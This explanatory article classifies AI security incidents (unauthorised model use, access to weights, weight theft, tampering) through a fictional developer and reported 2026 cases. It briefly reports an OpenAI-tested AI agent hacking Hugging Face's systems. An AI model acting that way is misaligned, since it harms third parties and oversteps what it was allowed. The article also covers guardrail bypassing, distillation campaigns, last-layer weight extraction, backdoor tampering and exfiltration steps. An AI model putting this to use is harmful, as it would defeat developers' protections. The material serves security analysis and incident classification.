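# What counts as hacking an AI model: theft of weights, tampering and unauthorised access

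## What model weights are, and four things "hacked" can mean

When people say an AI model was "hacked", they may mean that outsiders used it without permission, gained access to the files that hold it, copied those files, or changed them. Headlines use "hacked" for all four, and sometimes for other things. In CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026), for example, the hacker was an AI model that OpenAI was testing, and the victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for the public.

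Whether the four breaches count as distinct events matters in practice. Incident responders, who contain and investigate intrusions, need to know which breach occurred because a stolen password calls for a new password, while an altered model may have to go offline. Regulators must decide which events companies have to report, and journalists must decide what to call them. Forecasters put probabilities on questions such as whether someone will steal a leading developer's model by a given date, and the answer can depend on the definition of "steal". RAND (2024), a US research organisation, counted at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true only if some leaks do not count as thefts.

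### Numbers in files

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Training software starts with more or less random numbers and adjusts them a little at a time until the model does better on its training data. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, says the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes weights as sequences of numbers stored in one or more files. At two bytes per number, a common format, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps to itself, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

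Weights do nothing without software to load them and carry out the right operations in the right order. That order is the model's architecture. The architecture is a much smaller secret than the weights, and RAND noted that a thief might infer it from their structure. For most purposes, stealing the weight files therefore amounts to stealing the model.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during or after training. Inference is running a trained model to get answers from it.

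### Where the copies sit and who touches them

Suppose that a fictional developer, Norwell, trains a model called Tern in the usual way. During training, Tern's weights sit in the memory of a training cluster, a large group of specialised chips working together. The software regularly saves a checkpoint so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. These checkpoints, most of them unfinished versions of Tern, pile up in storage, and researchers load them to run tests or continue training. OpenAI does this kind of work on what it calls research supercomputers, and its *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* lists protecting weights among the aims of their design.

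When Norwell releases Tern, it copies a finished checkpoint to its inference servers, the machines that answer users. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights during inference, operators control the configuration of training clusters fairly tightly, while inference is spread over rented chips, shared data centres and many locations. The same checkpoint also stays on the inference servers for millions of requests, which gives an intruder time to reach it.

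Norwell may also sell Tern through a bigger company's cloud, such as Amazon's Bedrock service. AWS's *Data protection*, part of Amazon's documentation, explains that Amazon receives a model and copies the developer's software into accounts that Amazon's own team owns and operates. The developer cannot access those accounts, so if somebody broke into that copy of Tern, Norwell would presumably depend on Amazon to detect the break-in and report it. Backups are also easy to forget, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warned that an insecure backup can expose the weights however well the servers protect them.

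Few people need to handle the weights directly, and Tern's users have no access to them. RAND observed that most uses of weights do not require unrestricted reading of the whole file, so a researcher can often work with Tern through tools that do not release the file. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes a rule that two people must authorise access to weights. The company's policy, as quoted in the forum post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, also distinguishes insiders with standing access to systems that process weights, or the ability to request temporary access, from insiders with neither. Outside the developer, the concern is the people who run the buildings and machines. OpenAI named cloud engineers and data-centre technicians, along with anyone who abuses their credentials.

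### Why an answer does not hand over the weights

A user's question goes to an inference server. The server turns the text into numbers, multiplies them by Tern's weights through many layers of arithmetic, and gets a score for each word fragment that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Then it sends the answer to the user, who doesn't need any of the weights. The server needs every weight in readable form, because methods for computing on encrypted weights are not yet practical at this scale, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic explained.

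The answer carries some information about the weights. Take a toy model with two weights, 0.5 and 2, which multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. For the inputs 3 and 1 it returns 3.5, and many other pairs of weights would give the same answer. But someone who then tries 1 and 0 gets 0.5, which is the first weight, and can work out the second. Tern has perhaps a trillion weights in many layers, with steps between the layers that break this simple algebra, and its users see words instead of raw scores. RAND still included this kind of extraction among the attacks a developer should consider, though the experts it consulted were unsure how feasible it was.

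Distillation is a cheaper method that copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. A developer trains its own model on another model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported a warning from US agencies that six China-based companies had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The resulting models have different weights from the originals.

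### Four events at Norwell

Unauthorised use means getting answers from Tern without permission while the weights stay where they are. For example, an outsider might find the digital key that a customer's software uses to identify itself, and send Tern questions at that customer's expense. Norwell can cancel the key and refund the customer, but it can't take back the answers or undo the training of a rival model on them. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, relayed findings by Google's security researchers that fraudulent charges from this kind of theft, known as LLMjacking, had passed $100,000 in a single day and had reached $1 million in total at some organisations.

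Now suppose the outsider logs in to Norwell's checkpoint storage with an engineer's stolen password, opens a few folders and leaves. This is weight access, which means reaching the stored or loaded weights without permission, whether or not anyone copies or changes them. The outsider may have gained only some file names and knowledge of the way in. Norwell can close that route by changing the password, and it has lost little if nothing else happened, but it is hard to be sure that nothing else did. An account that can read files but not write to them lets an intruder copy the weights but not alter them. Encrypted weights are useless until someone decrypts them, as OpenAI pointed out, so an intruder who reaches an encrypted checkpoint without its key has hardly reached the weights.

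Weight theft occurs when a copy leaves Norwell's control without permission. Norwell's own files are unchanged, and Tern keeps answering customers. But the thief now has a second Tern and needs only hardware and suitable software to run it. Running it costs little compared with training. RAND cited an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand word fragments for a leading 2024 model. Norwell cannot see what people ask the copy or enforce its own rules on them. The thief can also train the copy further, for example to stop it refusing dangerous requests.

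Almost nothing about a theft of weights can be reversed. Even if Norwell changes every password it has, the stolen copy will still run. The closest comparison is with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. NTIA, a US government agency, wrote that developers of these models cannot rescind access or moderate use, because people who have downloaded the weights can pass them on by other means. NTIA was writing about deliberate release, but stolen weights are no easier to recall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that stolen weights would carry similar risks to open-weight models, potentially without any of the mitigations.

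Tampering with Tern means changing its weights, or the data and code that produce them, without permission. An intruder might replace the checkpoint that Norwell's servers load with a version trained to write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. That would be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the intruder chose. The intruder could then influence what Tern does for every customer who reaches the altered file, perhaps without having a copy of it. Norwell can restore an earlier checkpoint if it kept a clean one and can identify it. If the intruder slipped text into the training data instead, every later checkpoint may carry the change and Norwell may have to retrain. Insecure code that customers have already put into their products stays there until they find it. Even so, Norwell has a better chance of repairing Tern than of undoing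 the theft of a copy.

### Access to the model and access to its weights

Every paying customer has access to the model, meaning they can send it questions. Access to the weights means being able to read or write the files, and only a few people at Norwell have it. Someone who can read the weights can usually run them and so use the model too, but access to the model doesn't give a customer access to the weights. So "attackers gained access to Tern" could describe a stolen subscription or the first step in stealing the weights that Norwell paid to train.

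Reports on Fireworks AI, a startup that runs models for other companies, show how much the wording can vary. Intruders misused the company's internal credentials in early October 2026, and on October 24 they got in through a cloud provider. The first notice reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report. The company revised that in November, and Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quoted it as saying that for a limited set of accounts the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". 林 wrote that intruders had accessed incomplete model weights. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese report, said in a heading that unfinished weights had leaked, but described only illegal access in the text below it. Greig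 wrote that the criminals "stole" AI-specific data.

Those words could describe either weight access or weight theft. "Incomplete" is also ambiguous, because it could mean a checkpoint from the middle of training, which is a working but weaker model, or half of a weight file, which is probably not much use by itself.

Hugging Face described the July 2026 intrusion into its own systems more carefully. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials and, separately, no evidence of tampering with public models. Separating the two makes sense for Hugging Face because copying a model matters little when anyone may download it, but a secret change could reach everyone who downloads it afterwards.

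### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security has long sorted harms by which of three properties they damage: confidentiality (secrecy), integrity (freedom from unauthorised change) and availability (the system works when people need it). *AI Integrity*, from the think tank IAPS, applies these properties to AI and argues that integrity gets too little attention. Weight theft is a loss of confidentiality, and tampering is a loss of integrity.

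People who choose defences often have no reason to distinguish theft from alteration. RAND's guide to securing deployed models treats weights "stolen or altered" as one hazard, and recommends encryption and access controls for both. That works before an intrusion, but afterwards Norwell has to know whether to look for a copy of its weights elsewhere or for changes to its own copy.

The four events don't include attacks on availability. An attacker might delete Tern's checkpoints, or encrypt them and demand a ransom. Encryption does change the files, but the harm is that Norwell cannot use them. A good backup solves that problem, but it is also one more copy that somebody could steal. If the attacker also threatens to publish the weights and is able to do so, a theft has happened too.

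Weight access is harder to classify. On a strict view, Norwell loses confidentiality as soon as an outsider can read the files, even if the outsider copies nothing. Others would say only that confidentiality is at risk, and that integrity is too if the outsider can also change the files.

Unauthorised use fits worst, because Tern's weights remain secret, unchanged and in working order. Availability suffers if the intruder's requests crowd out paying customers, and distillation arguably leaks something confidential. Otherwise Norwell or its customer has suffered a theft of service, much as when someone taps a power line, and its traces are in account records and bills, not in the weight files.

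## Establishing that someone used a model without permission

Unauthorised use leaves no trace in the weight files, so an investigator needs other evidence that someone got answers from the model and that whoever controls access had not permitted that person to get them in that way. Contracts and account lists establish who had permission. The rest of the evidence is the route the requests took and the logs of the inference service.

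At Norwell, each request to Tern carries the customer's digital key, usually called an API key. The server logs the time, the key, the version of Tern, the network address that sent the request and the amount of text that went each way. It may also keep the questions and answers, though some business customers negotiate an exemption. The log shows which key was used, but not who used it. If a bakery chain's key normally sends 2,000 requests a day from one address and one night sends 90,000 from forty addresses, somebody else probably has the key. Norwell still has to ask the bakery, because a new app could also explain the increase.

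### Four ways to get answers

Stolen credentials are the plainest case, because only the customer had permission to use the model. The thief's requests still appear in the log under the customer's name. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, who collected AI keys while breaking into other companies. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack further organisations, including a French retail chain. Those requests looked like the key owner's until somebody examined their purpose.

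An outsider may not need to steal anything if the developer has misconfigured the service. Suppose Norwell puts an unannounced version of Tern at a web address that differs from the public one only in the version name, and the server accepts any valid key. A customer who guesses the address can use the new version. If Norwell had said that only named partners could use it, it would be hard to argue that the server's accepting the key amounted to permission. The log should make this case easy to spot, because it will show an account that is not on the partner list using the restricted version.

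Insiders can also share their own access. An evaluator at one of Norwell's contractors might give friends her login. Her permission to use the model does not extend to them, but their use is hard to detect because every request comes from a valid account. Signs might include two sessions open at once or tasks unrelated to her job.

People disagree about whether a paying customer who breaks the terms is an unauthorised user. Say a marketing firm opens an account in its own name, pays its bills and uses Tern to write spam. On a strict reading, Norwell permits only what its terms allow, so the firm is an unauthorised user. But that reading makes nearly all misuse of a model unauthorised use, so the term no longer identifies failures of access control. The US Supreme Court faced a similar choice in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate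 database in exchange for money had not broken the federal computer-crime statute, because he was entitled to use that database. By analogy, the spammer is an authorised user who broke a contract, and so is a customer who jailbreaks Tern, meaning that they get it to do things it would normally refuse. But someone who got an account with a false name or a stolen credit card is an unauthorised user, because Norwell never agreed to serve that person.

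### Microsoft's case over stolen Azure keys

The best-documented legal case involves both stolen keys and resale. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to businesses through its Azure OpenAI service. On 19 December 2024, it sued ten people in a federal court in Virginia. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft accused them of using stolen keys and custom software to break into the computers that run the service. The case became public in January. In February 2025, Microsoft amended its complaint to name four developers. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) placed them in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The Record reported that Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names.

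Microsoft alleged that the group, which it calls Storm-2139, used compromised credentials to get into customers' accounts, bypassed the safety guardrails and sold the access along with instructions for producing harmful material, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, puts the output at thousands of images. To link a person to the scheme, Microsoft alleged in the amended complaint that one defendant controlled a website, code repositories and stolen keys used in it.

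The buyers paid for access, but they were unauthorised users too, because the seller had no right to sell it. The claims CyberScoop listed in Microsoft's case include computer fraud, racketeering and trespass to chattels, which is interference with someone else's property. Microsoft could bring all of these claims even if nobody had copied the model's weights.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

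On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) explained that permission to use the model was limited to a dozen named partners and around 40 other organisations, which got access for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

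Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. The forum was a Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased models. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's explanation of how they got in. One member had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through a company for which that person had done contract work. The group then guessed where Mythos was online from the format Anthropic had used for other models. A data breach at Mercor, a startup that works on AI training with several large developers, had exposed details of that format.

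Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traced the Mercor breach to a compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used, and put the amount of data allegedly stolen at about four terabytes. The forum did not need much skill to gain access. A security executive quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) said it took only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess".

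It is unclear whether the contractor's permission covered Mythos. If it did, the contractor shared that access with people who had no permission. If it did not, the contractor was also an unauthorised user, and the vendor's system failed to check which models the account could reach. The account in Tom's Hardware is closer to the second possibility. It reported that the worker used access to Anthropic's services to breach the protected environment around Mythos, then opened the model up to colleagues. The event counts as unauthorised use either way, because the rest of the group lacked permission.

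The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration to show that Mythos had answered them. The demonstration is good proof that they could use Mythos that day. Bloomberg relied largely on one anonymous source for what happened on other days. That person said the group used Mythos regularly, stuck to tasks such as building simple websites so that Anthropic would not notice, and could also reach several other unreleased Anthropic models.

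If the person was right about the start date, the use lasted at least from 7 to 21 April. Quiroz-Gutierrez (*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, 2026) wrote on 23 April, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. Accounts differ on who discovered the breach. Hart (*Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating*, 2026) wrote in April that a reporter uncovered it, not Anthropic. O'Brien (*China may have accessed Mythos*, 2026) wrote in June that the group had reportedly had access for two weeks before Anthropic discovered the breach and cut the group off. Hart's version fits Anthropic's first statement better, since the company said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through one of its vendors' environments.

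Anthropic should have been able to notice the unauthorised use. Hart quoted the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who said the company can log and track the use of its models, and with so few permitted users an extra group ought to stand out. But building a small website through an evaluator's account looks a lot like ordinary evaluation work.

### "Leak", "breach" and "unauthorised access"

Anthropic and Bloomberg both used the word "unauthorized", which fits the evidence. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the users had "leaked" the model. That is misleading, because a leaked model is usually one whose weights are in circulation, as with the irreversible leak that RAND counted in 2024, and Mythos's weights were not. People had also already used "leak" for an earlier event, when an unsecured data store exposed the model's existence before launch, so a reader who searches for "the Mythos leak"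 may find an incident in which nobody used the model.

"Breach" is harder to fault. Someone did get past a restriction, and Hart and The Next Web both used the word. But The Next Web also wrote that the guessed address made this different from a conventional data breach or intrusion, and many readers will assume that a breach means stolen records. Tom's Hardware came closest to suggesting something worse when it wrote that the breach may have "exposed" a number of proprietary models and that the group knew about Anthropic's "file systems". Bloomberg wrote that the group guessed an online location, which The Next Web called a URL. An address that accepts questions is different from a folder of weight files, and the group demonstrated a model answering questions.

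Access can also be wrongly called "unauthorised" when people disagree about who gives the authorisation. In June 2026 the US government restricted exports of Mythos and its consumer version, Fable 5. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, the OECD's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026), attributed this to "unauthorized access" by a South Korean telecom company with suspected Chinese ties. But according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier at the center of Anthropic's...*, the company was one of roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic had added to Project Glasswing early that month. The White House then ordered Anthropic to revoke the access. If this account is right, SK Telecom had permission until its access was revoked, and the government objected to Anthropic's choice of customer.

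Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported from one unnamed source that the White House suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. He added that it was unclear which organisation this was or how it got in. Anthropic told him that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the export limits. There isn't enough evidence to classify the case without a named user, a known route or logs.

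### Did Anthropic rule out weight theft?

Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...* is a prediction market on whether a leading developer will disclose a theft of weights before 2027. Soon after the April access, an account marked as a bot bet "no" and wrote that Anthropic had disclosed the Mythos incident but "explicitly stated weights were not stolen".

Anthropic's statement, as SiliconANGLE reported it, contains no such denial and does not mention weights. The company said that it was investigating and had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems. The closest thing to the trader's claim came from a journalist, Hart, who said the group had not managed a "wholesale theft of the model".

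The trader was still probably right that nobody stole the weights. Evaluating a model normally means sending it questions, so a vendor doing this work doesn't need the weights. If Anthropic's systems were unaffected and the vendor had no weights, the group had none to copy. A forecaster can reasonably infer this from Anthropic's statement about its systems, but should not attribute the inference to Anthropic, and it would fail if the vendor did have a copy.

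Anthropic can explicitly rule out access to weights when it wants to, as it did after an intrusion in October 2026. Researchers at the company Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, and reached some sales, personnel and IT data. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that the researchers had not accessed model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. The trader can't have confused the two events, because the comment described the end of 2026 as seven months away, which dates it to about the end of May.

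### How distillation works

So far the answers have mattered mostly for what the user did with them, such as making images or small websites. Someone can also use them to train another model.

Imagine that a rival of Norwell's wants its own small model, Minnow, to write code as well as Tern does. It prepares a few hundred thousand programming tasks, sends them to Tern and saves the answers. It throws out the bad ones, for example those where the code doesn't run. Then it trains Minnow on what is left. Minnow reads a task and the beginning of Tern's answer, and gives a probability to every word fragment that might come next. Suppose Tern's next fragment was "return" and Minnow gave it a probability of 0.2. The training software computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 1.6. It then adjusts Minnow's weights slightly so that "return" becomes more likely.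 At a probability of 0.6 the penalty would be about 0.5. Over the whole collection, training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

penalty = −Σ log p(next fragment of Tern's answer | the task and the answer so far)

After enough adjustments, Minnow tends to write what Tern would have written on tasks like these. Minnow may have far fewer weights than Tern, arranged differently.

The rival can also use Tern to grade Minnow's answers in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and the training software makes it more likely to repeat the ones that score well. Both methods work better with the teacher's reasoning, the working it writes before its final answer, because that gives the student more steps to imitate. For this reason Anthropic now shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, and much of what it reported in 2026 was about labs trying to get the full text.

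### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of running such campaigns through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report named seven. The counts are in exchanges, each consisting of a request and its answer.

| Company | February 2026 report | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
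| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | named, no count |
| SenseTime | not named | named, no count |

The September counts total about 190 million, against some 16 million in February, but they cover different periods, so they give only a rough idea of growth. They are also not counts of training examples. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training systems. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as those of its own model, Kimi, and kept at least some of them for training. Its customers got answers from Claude without knowing it, but Moonshot was the unauthorised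 user.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so these companies had no permission to use it, whatever they meant to do with the answers. They reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. Some of the accounts were set up with stolen cards, and some of the API keys belonged to real companies, so a single campaign could involve both stolen credentials and false identities.

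A single request is not enough to identify distillation. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any customer might send that prompt, so investigators look for thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic linked the accounts to companies using network addresses, payment methods and request metadata. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Timing also helped in MiniMax's case, because nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

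These findings come from Anthropic, which is accusing its competitors, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. Anthropic said that other companies had seen the same actors in some cases. The evidence for coordinated use through fake accounts is detailed, but it is harder for Anthropic to tell how much Claude's outputs contributed to any particular rival model, because the training happened elsewhere.

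### Copying one real layer

Researchers have also obtained some of a model's actual weights through its interface. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

They used the structure of a language model's last layer, which takes a list of internal numbers (2,048 of them in babbage) and multiplies it by a grid of weights to get a score for each of about 50,000 word fragments. Because all the scores come from the same 2,048 numbers, they cannot all vary independently. For example, a much smaller model might have two internal numbers, a and b, and score three possible fragments as a, b and a + b. Anyone who sees a few sets of scores will notice that the third is always the sum of the other two. From this they can tell that there are two internal numbers and how the last layer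 combines them.

For real models, the researchers collected more sets of scores than there were internal numbers and used linear algebra to count the independent directions, which gave the model's width. The directions also gave the layer's weights up to a change of coordinates, meaning that the internal numbers were mixed together in some unknown way. Ordinary users don't see 50,000 scores, so the researchers reconstructed them using two features of the interface, one that returned the probabilities of the top few fragments and another that let users make chosen fragments more or less likely.

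The researchers also found the width of a much bigger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The method did not recover the earlier layers, which hold most of the weights in a model like Tern. With 16,000 internal numbers and 200,000 fragments, Tern's last layer would hold 3.2 billion weights, about a third of one per cent of a trillion. By 2026, the campaigns that Anthropic was reporting targeted answers and reasoning, which are far more useful to a competitor than a single layer.

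The experiment matters for definitions because the weights were extracted through the interface, without anyone touching a file. Using the interface therefore does not rule out weight theft, which depends on whether the weights themselves were extracted.

### Is distillation theft?

Anthropic's September report defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them in another model without authorisation. It also describes attempts to "exfiltrate" Claude's reasoning, a word security specialists normally use for copying files out of a network.

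There is a decent case for this language. A competitor gets abilities that cost someone else a great deal to develop, for a fraction of the time and money. The developer can't recall them, any more than it could recall stolen weights. Anthropic says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the student model. RAND's 2024 work on protecting weights included "mimicry" of weights. That makes sense for a developer deciding what to defend against, since a rival with a close imitation may be as bad for it as a rival with the original.

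One argument against treating distillation as theft is that it is a standard technique, which AI companies use all the time to make smaller versions of their own models. Fortune (2026), reporting the February accusations, raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. The developer also sells its model's answers, and it sent these out on purpose, although the customers lied about who they were. Companies that trained their models on other people's writing without asking are in an awkward position to object. The student model is also only an imitation. The rival needs its own model to train and the hardware to train it on, and it has to keep requesting answers, which gives the developer time to catch it. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

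Distillation is harder to count as an event than copying a weight file, because it has no clear end, whereas a copy is fairly clearly complete when the whole file has left. If 151 million exchanges are a theft of Claude, it is not obvious whether 400,000 are, or 4,000, and the answer would depend on how much the student model learned from them. Forecasting questions usually avoid this problem by requiring that the weights themselves be taken. That seems the better rule for classification too. Distillation would then count as unauthorised use when the access was unauthorised, and the record would give the number of accounts and exchanges.

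According to Anthropic, SenseTime's training material included conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. The vendors had bought them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations. If a conversation began in a legitimate app, Anthropic's logs might show only a permitted customer asking a question and getting an answer.

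## Establishing that weights were stolen

Someone who has stolen Tern's weights can run the model on other hardware, so Norwell's inference logs won't record what the thief does with it. The evidence has to come from the intrusion, or from the copy if it turns up. Norwell's investigators start by working out how far the intruder got.

### From entry to a working copy

In the interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's work on weight theft, outlined a typical attack. The attacker gets malicious code to run on an employee's computer, moves from there to the company's servers, finds the weights, copies them and sends them out.

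An engineer at Norwell might open a message that installs the malicious code, which gives the intruder entry. The intruder then uses the engineer's permissions to reach the checkpoint storage and the key that decrypts it, which gives access to the weights. A program copies the files to another machine inside Norwell's network, and the copy goes from there to a machine that Norwell does not control. Finally, the thief puts the files together, adds software that fits Tern's architecture, and gets the model to answer a question. Login, storage and network traffic logs may capture every step except the last, which happens on the thief's hardware.

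Researchers disagree about how far an attack must get to succeed. RAND scored an attack technique as successful if it directly helped an attacker towards the weights, even if it did not give full access. That makes sense for rating techniques, but counting incidents this way could make a stolen password a theft of weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) used a much stricter test in its calculations, where an attack fails if the defender detects it before the whole model is out. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) studied theft from small wireless devices, not data centres, and judged success partly by the copied model's accuracy. The copy could keep its full accuracy even with some errors in the weights.

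It is best to classify an event as theft once a copy of the weights leaves the owner's control, because until then Norwell can still delete the copy. Waiting for proof that the thief has run Tern would leave most thefts uncounted, because Norwell would rarely find out. An encrypted copy that leaves without its key is a doubtful case, since the thief does not yet have usable weights. Norwell should still record that it left, because the thief may get the key later.

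### Access without proof of copying

Investigators can often establish that an intruder reached some files, but not what happened next. Hugging Face's July 2026 intrusion is a fairly good example of how such findings narrow. When the company first reported access to some internal datasets, it was still checking whether customers were affected. Later, Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reported that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with cybersecurity challenges. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company found no bulk database extraction from the machines it examined, but he warned that this does not rule out that some data was taken.

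The reliability of a finding of "no evidence of copying" depends on the records. Suppose an intruder spent six hours in Norwell's checkpoint storage. If the log covers all six hours and shows that the intruder only listed some folders, Norwell can be fairly confident that nobody copied Tern that way. If Norwell has no log, or the intruder could edit it, the same finding means only that Norwell doesn't know. If the log shows the intruder's account reading every weight file, but the network records are missing, then a theft is quite likely, and telling the public there is "no evidence of copying" would be misleading.

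The word "accessed" is also ambiguous. A program that opens a file on a remote server receives its contents, so someone who opened Tern's weight files from outside Norwell has a copy of whatever they opened. But someone who loaded the files on a hijacked server inside Norwell doesn't have a copy unless that server then sent them out.

Investigators cannot always establish what was stolen. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which began in 2019, attackers used a software update to plant hidden access in 18,000 organisations. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the attackers had about 14 months of undetected access and sent out very large amounts of information, the content of which is still not fully known.

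If investigators find that an intruder had access to the weights but have no proof of copying, they should record the incident as weight access, with theft undetermined. The entry should include the dates, what the intruder's account could read and decrypt, and which logs survive. Fireworks AI's statement that a breach had "affected" incomplete models belongs in this category until someone shows that the intruder took a copy.

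### RAND's study and its security levels

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which covers only "theft, copying, or mimicry" of the weights of the most advanced models. Mimicry includes distillation. RAND acknowledged that integrity, availability and the misuse of legitimate interfaces matter, but left them out of the report. Its list of attacks therefore omits the poisoning of training data and does not cover everything that can go wrong with a model.

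The researchers interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 worked at leading AI companies and six in government national security. They also searched published records for real attacks. They identified 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, ranging from unpatched software and guessed passwords to bribery and a military takeover of the building. They found real cases of most vectors, though not necessarily against AI companies. The experts then helped rate how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker. Eight vectors looked feasible only for the two strongest classes, which consist mostly of states.

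RAND defined a security level for each class of attacker and suggested measures for reaching it. The budgets in this table come from Nevo's interview. The last column lists measures that would also help prove or rule out a theft afterwards.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Budget for one attack | Measures that bear on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000 | A log of access to sensitive files |
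| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | up to $10,000 | Monitoring of all copies of the weights on the network |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | up to $1 million | Automatic alerts for unusual behaviour; software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state groups | up to $10 million | Monitoring logs that hardware protects; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
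| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | perhaps $1 billion | Weights kept on an isolated network, except in production |

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5. The experts mostly agreed about the first two levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

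They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, and others thought this limit unnecessary or impractical. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an argument for keeping the number low, which is that small doubts about individual employees add up quickly. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights, and the company is 98 per cent sure that each one won't leak them. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent. The 98 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that each employee decides independently.

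### How long two terabytes take to leave

The size of the weights helps investigators because it puts a lower limit on how long a transfer takes:

time = size in bits ÷ bits sent per second

Tern's two terabytes come to 16 trillion bits. Transferring them takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. These figures assume that the thief has the whole connection and nothing interrupts the transfer.

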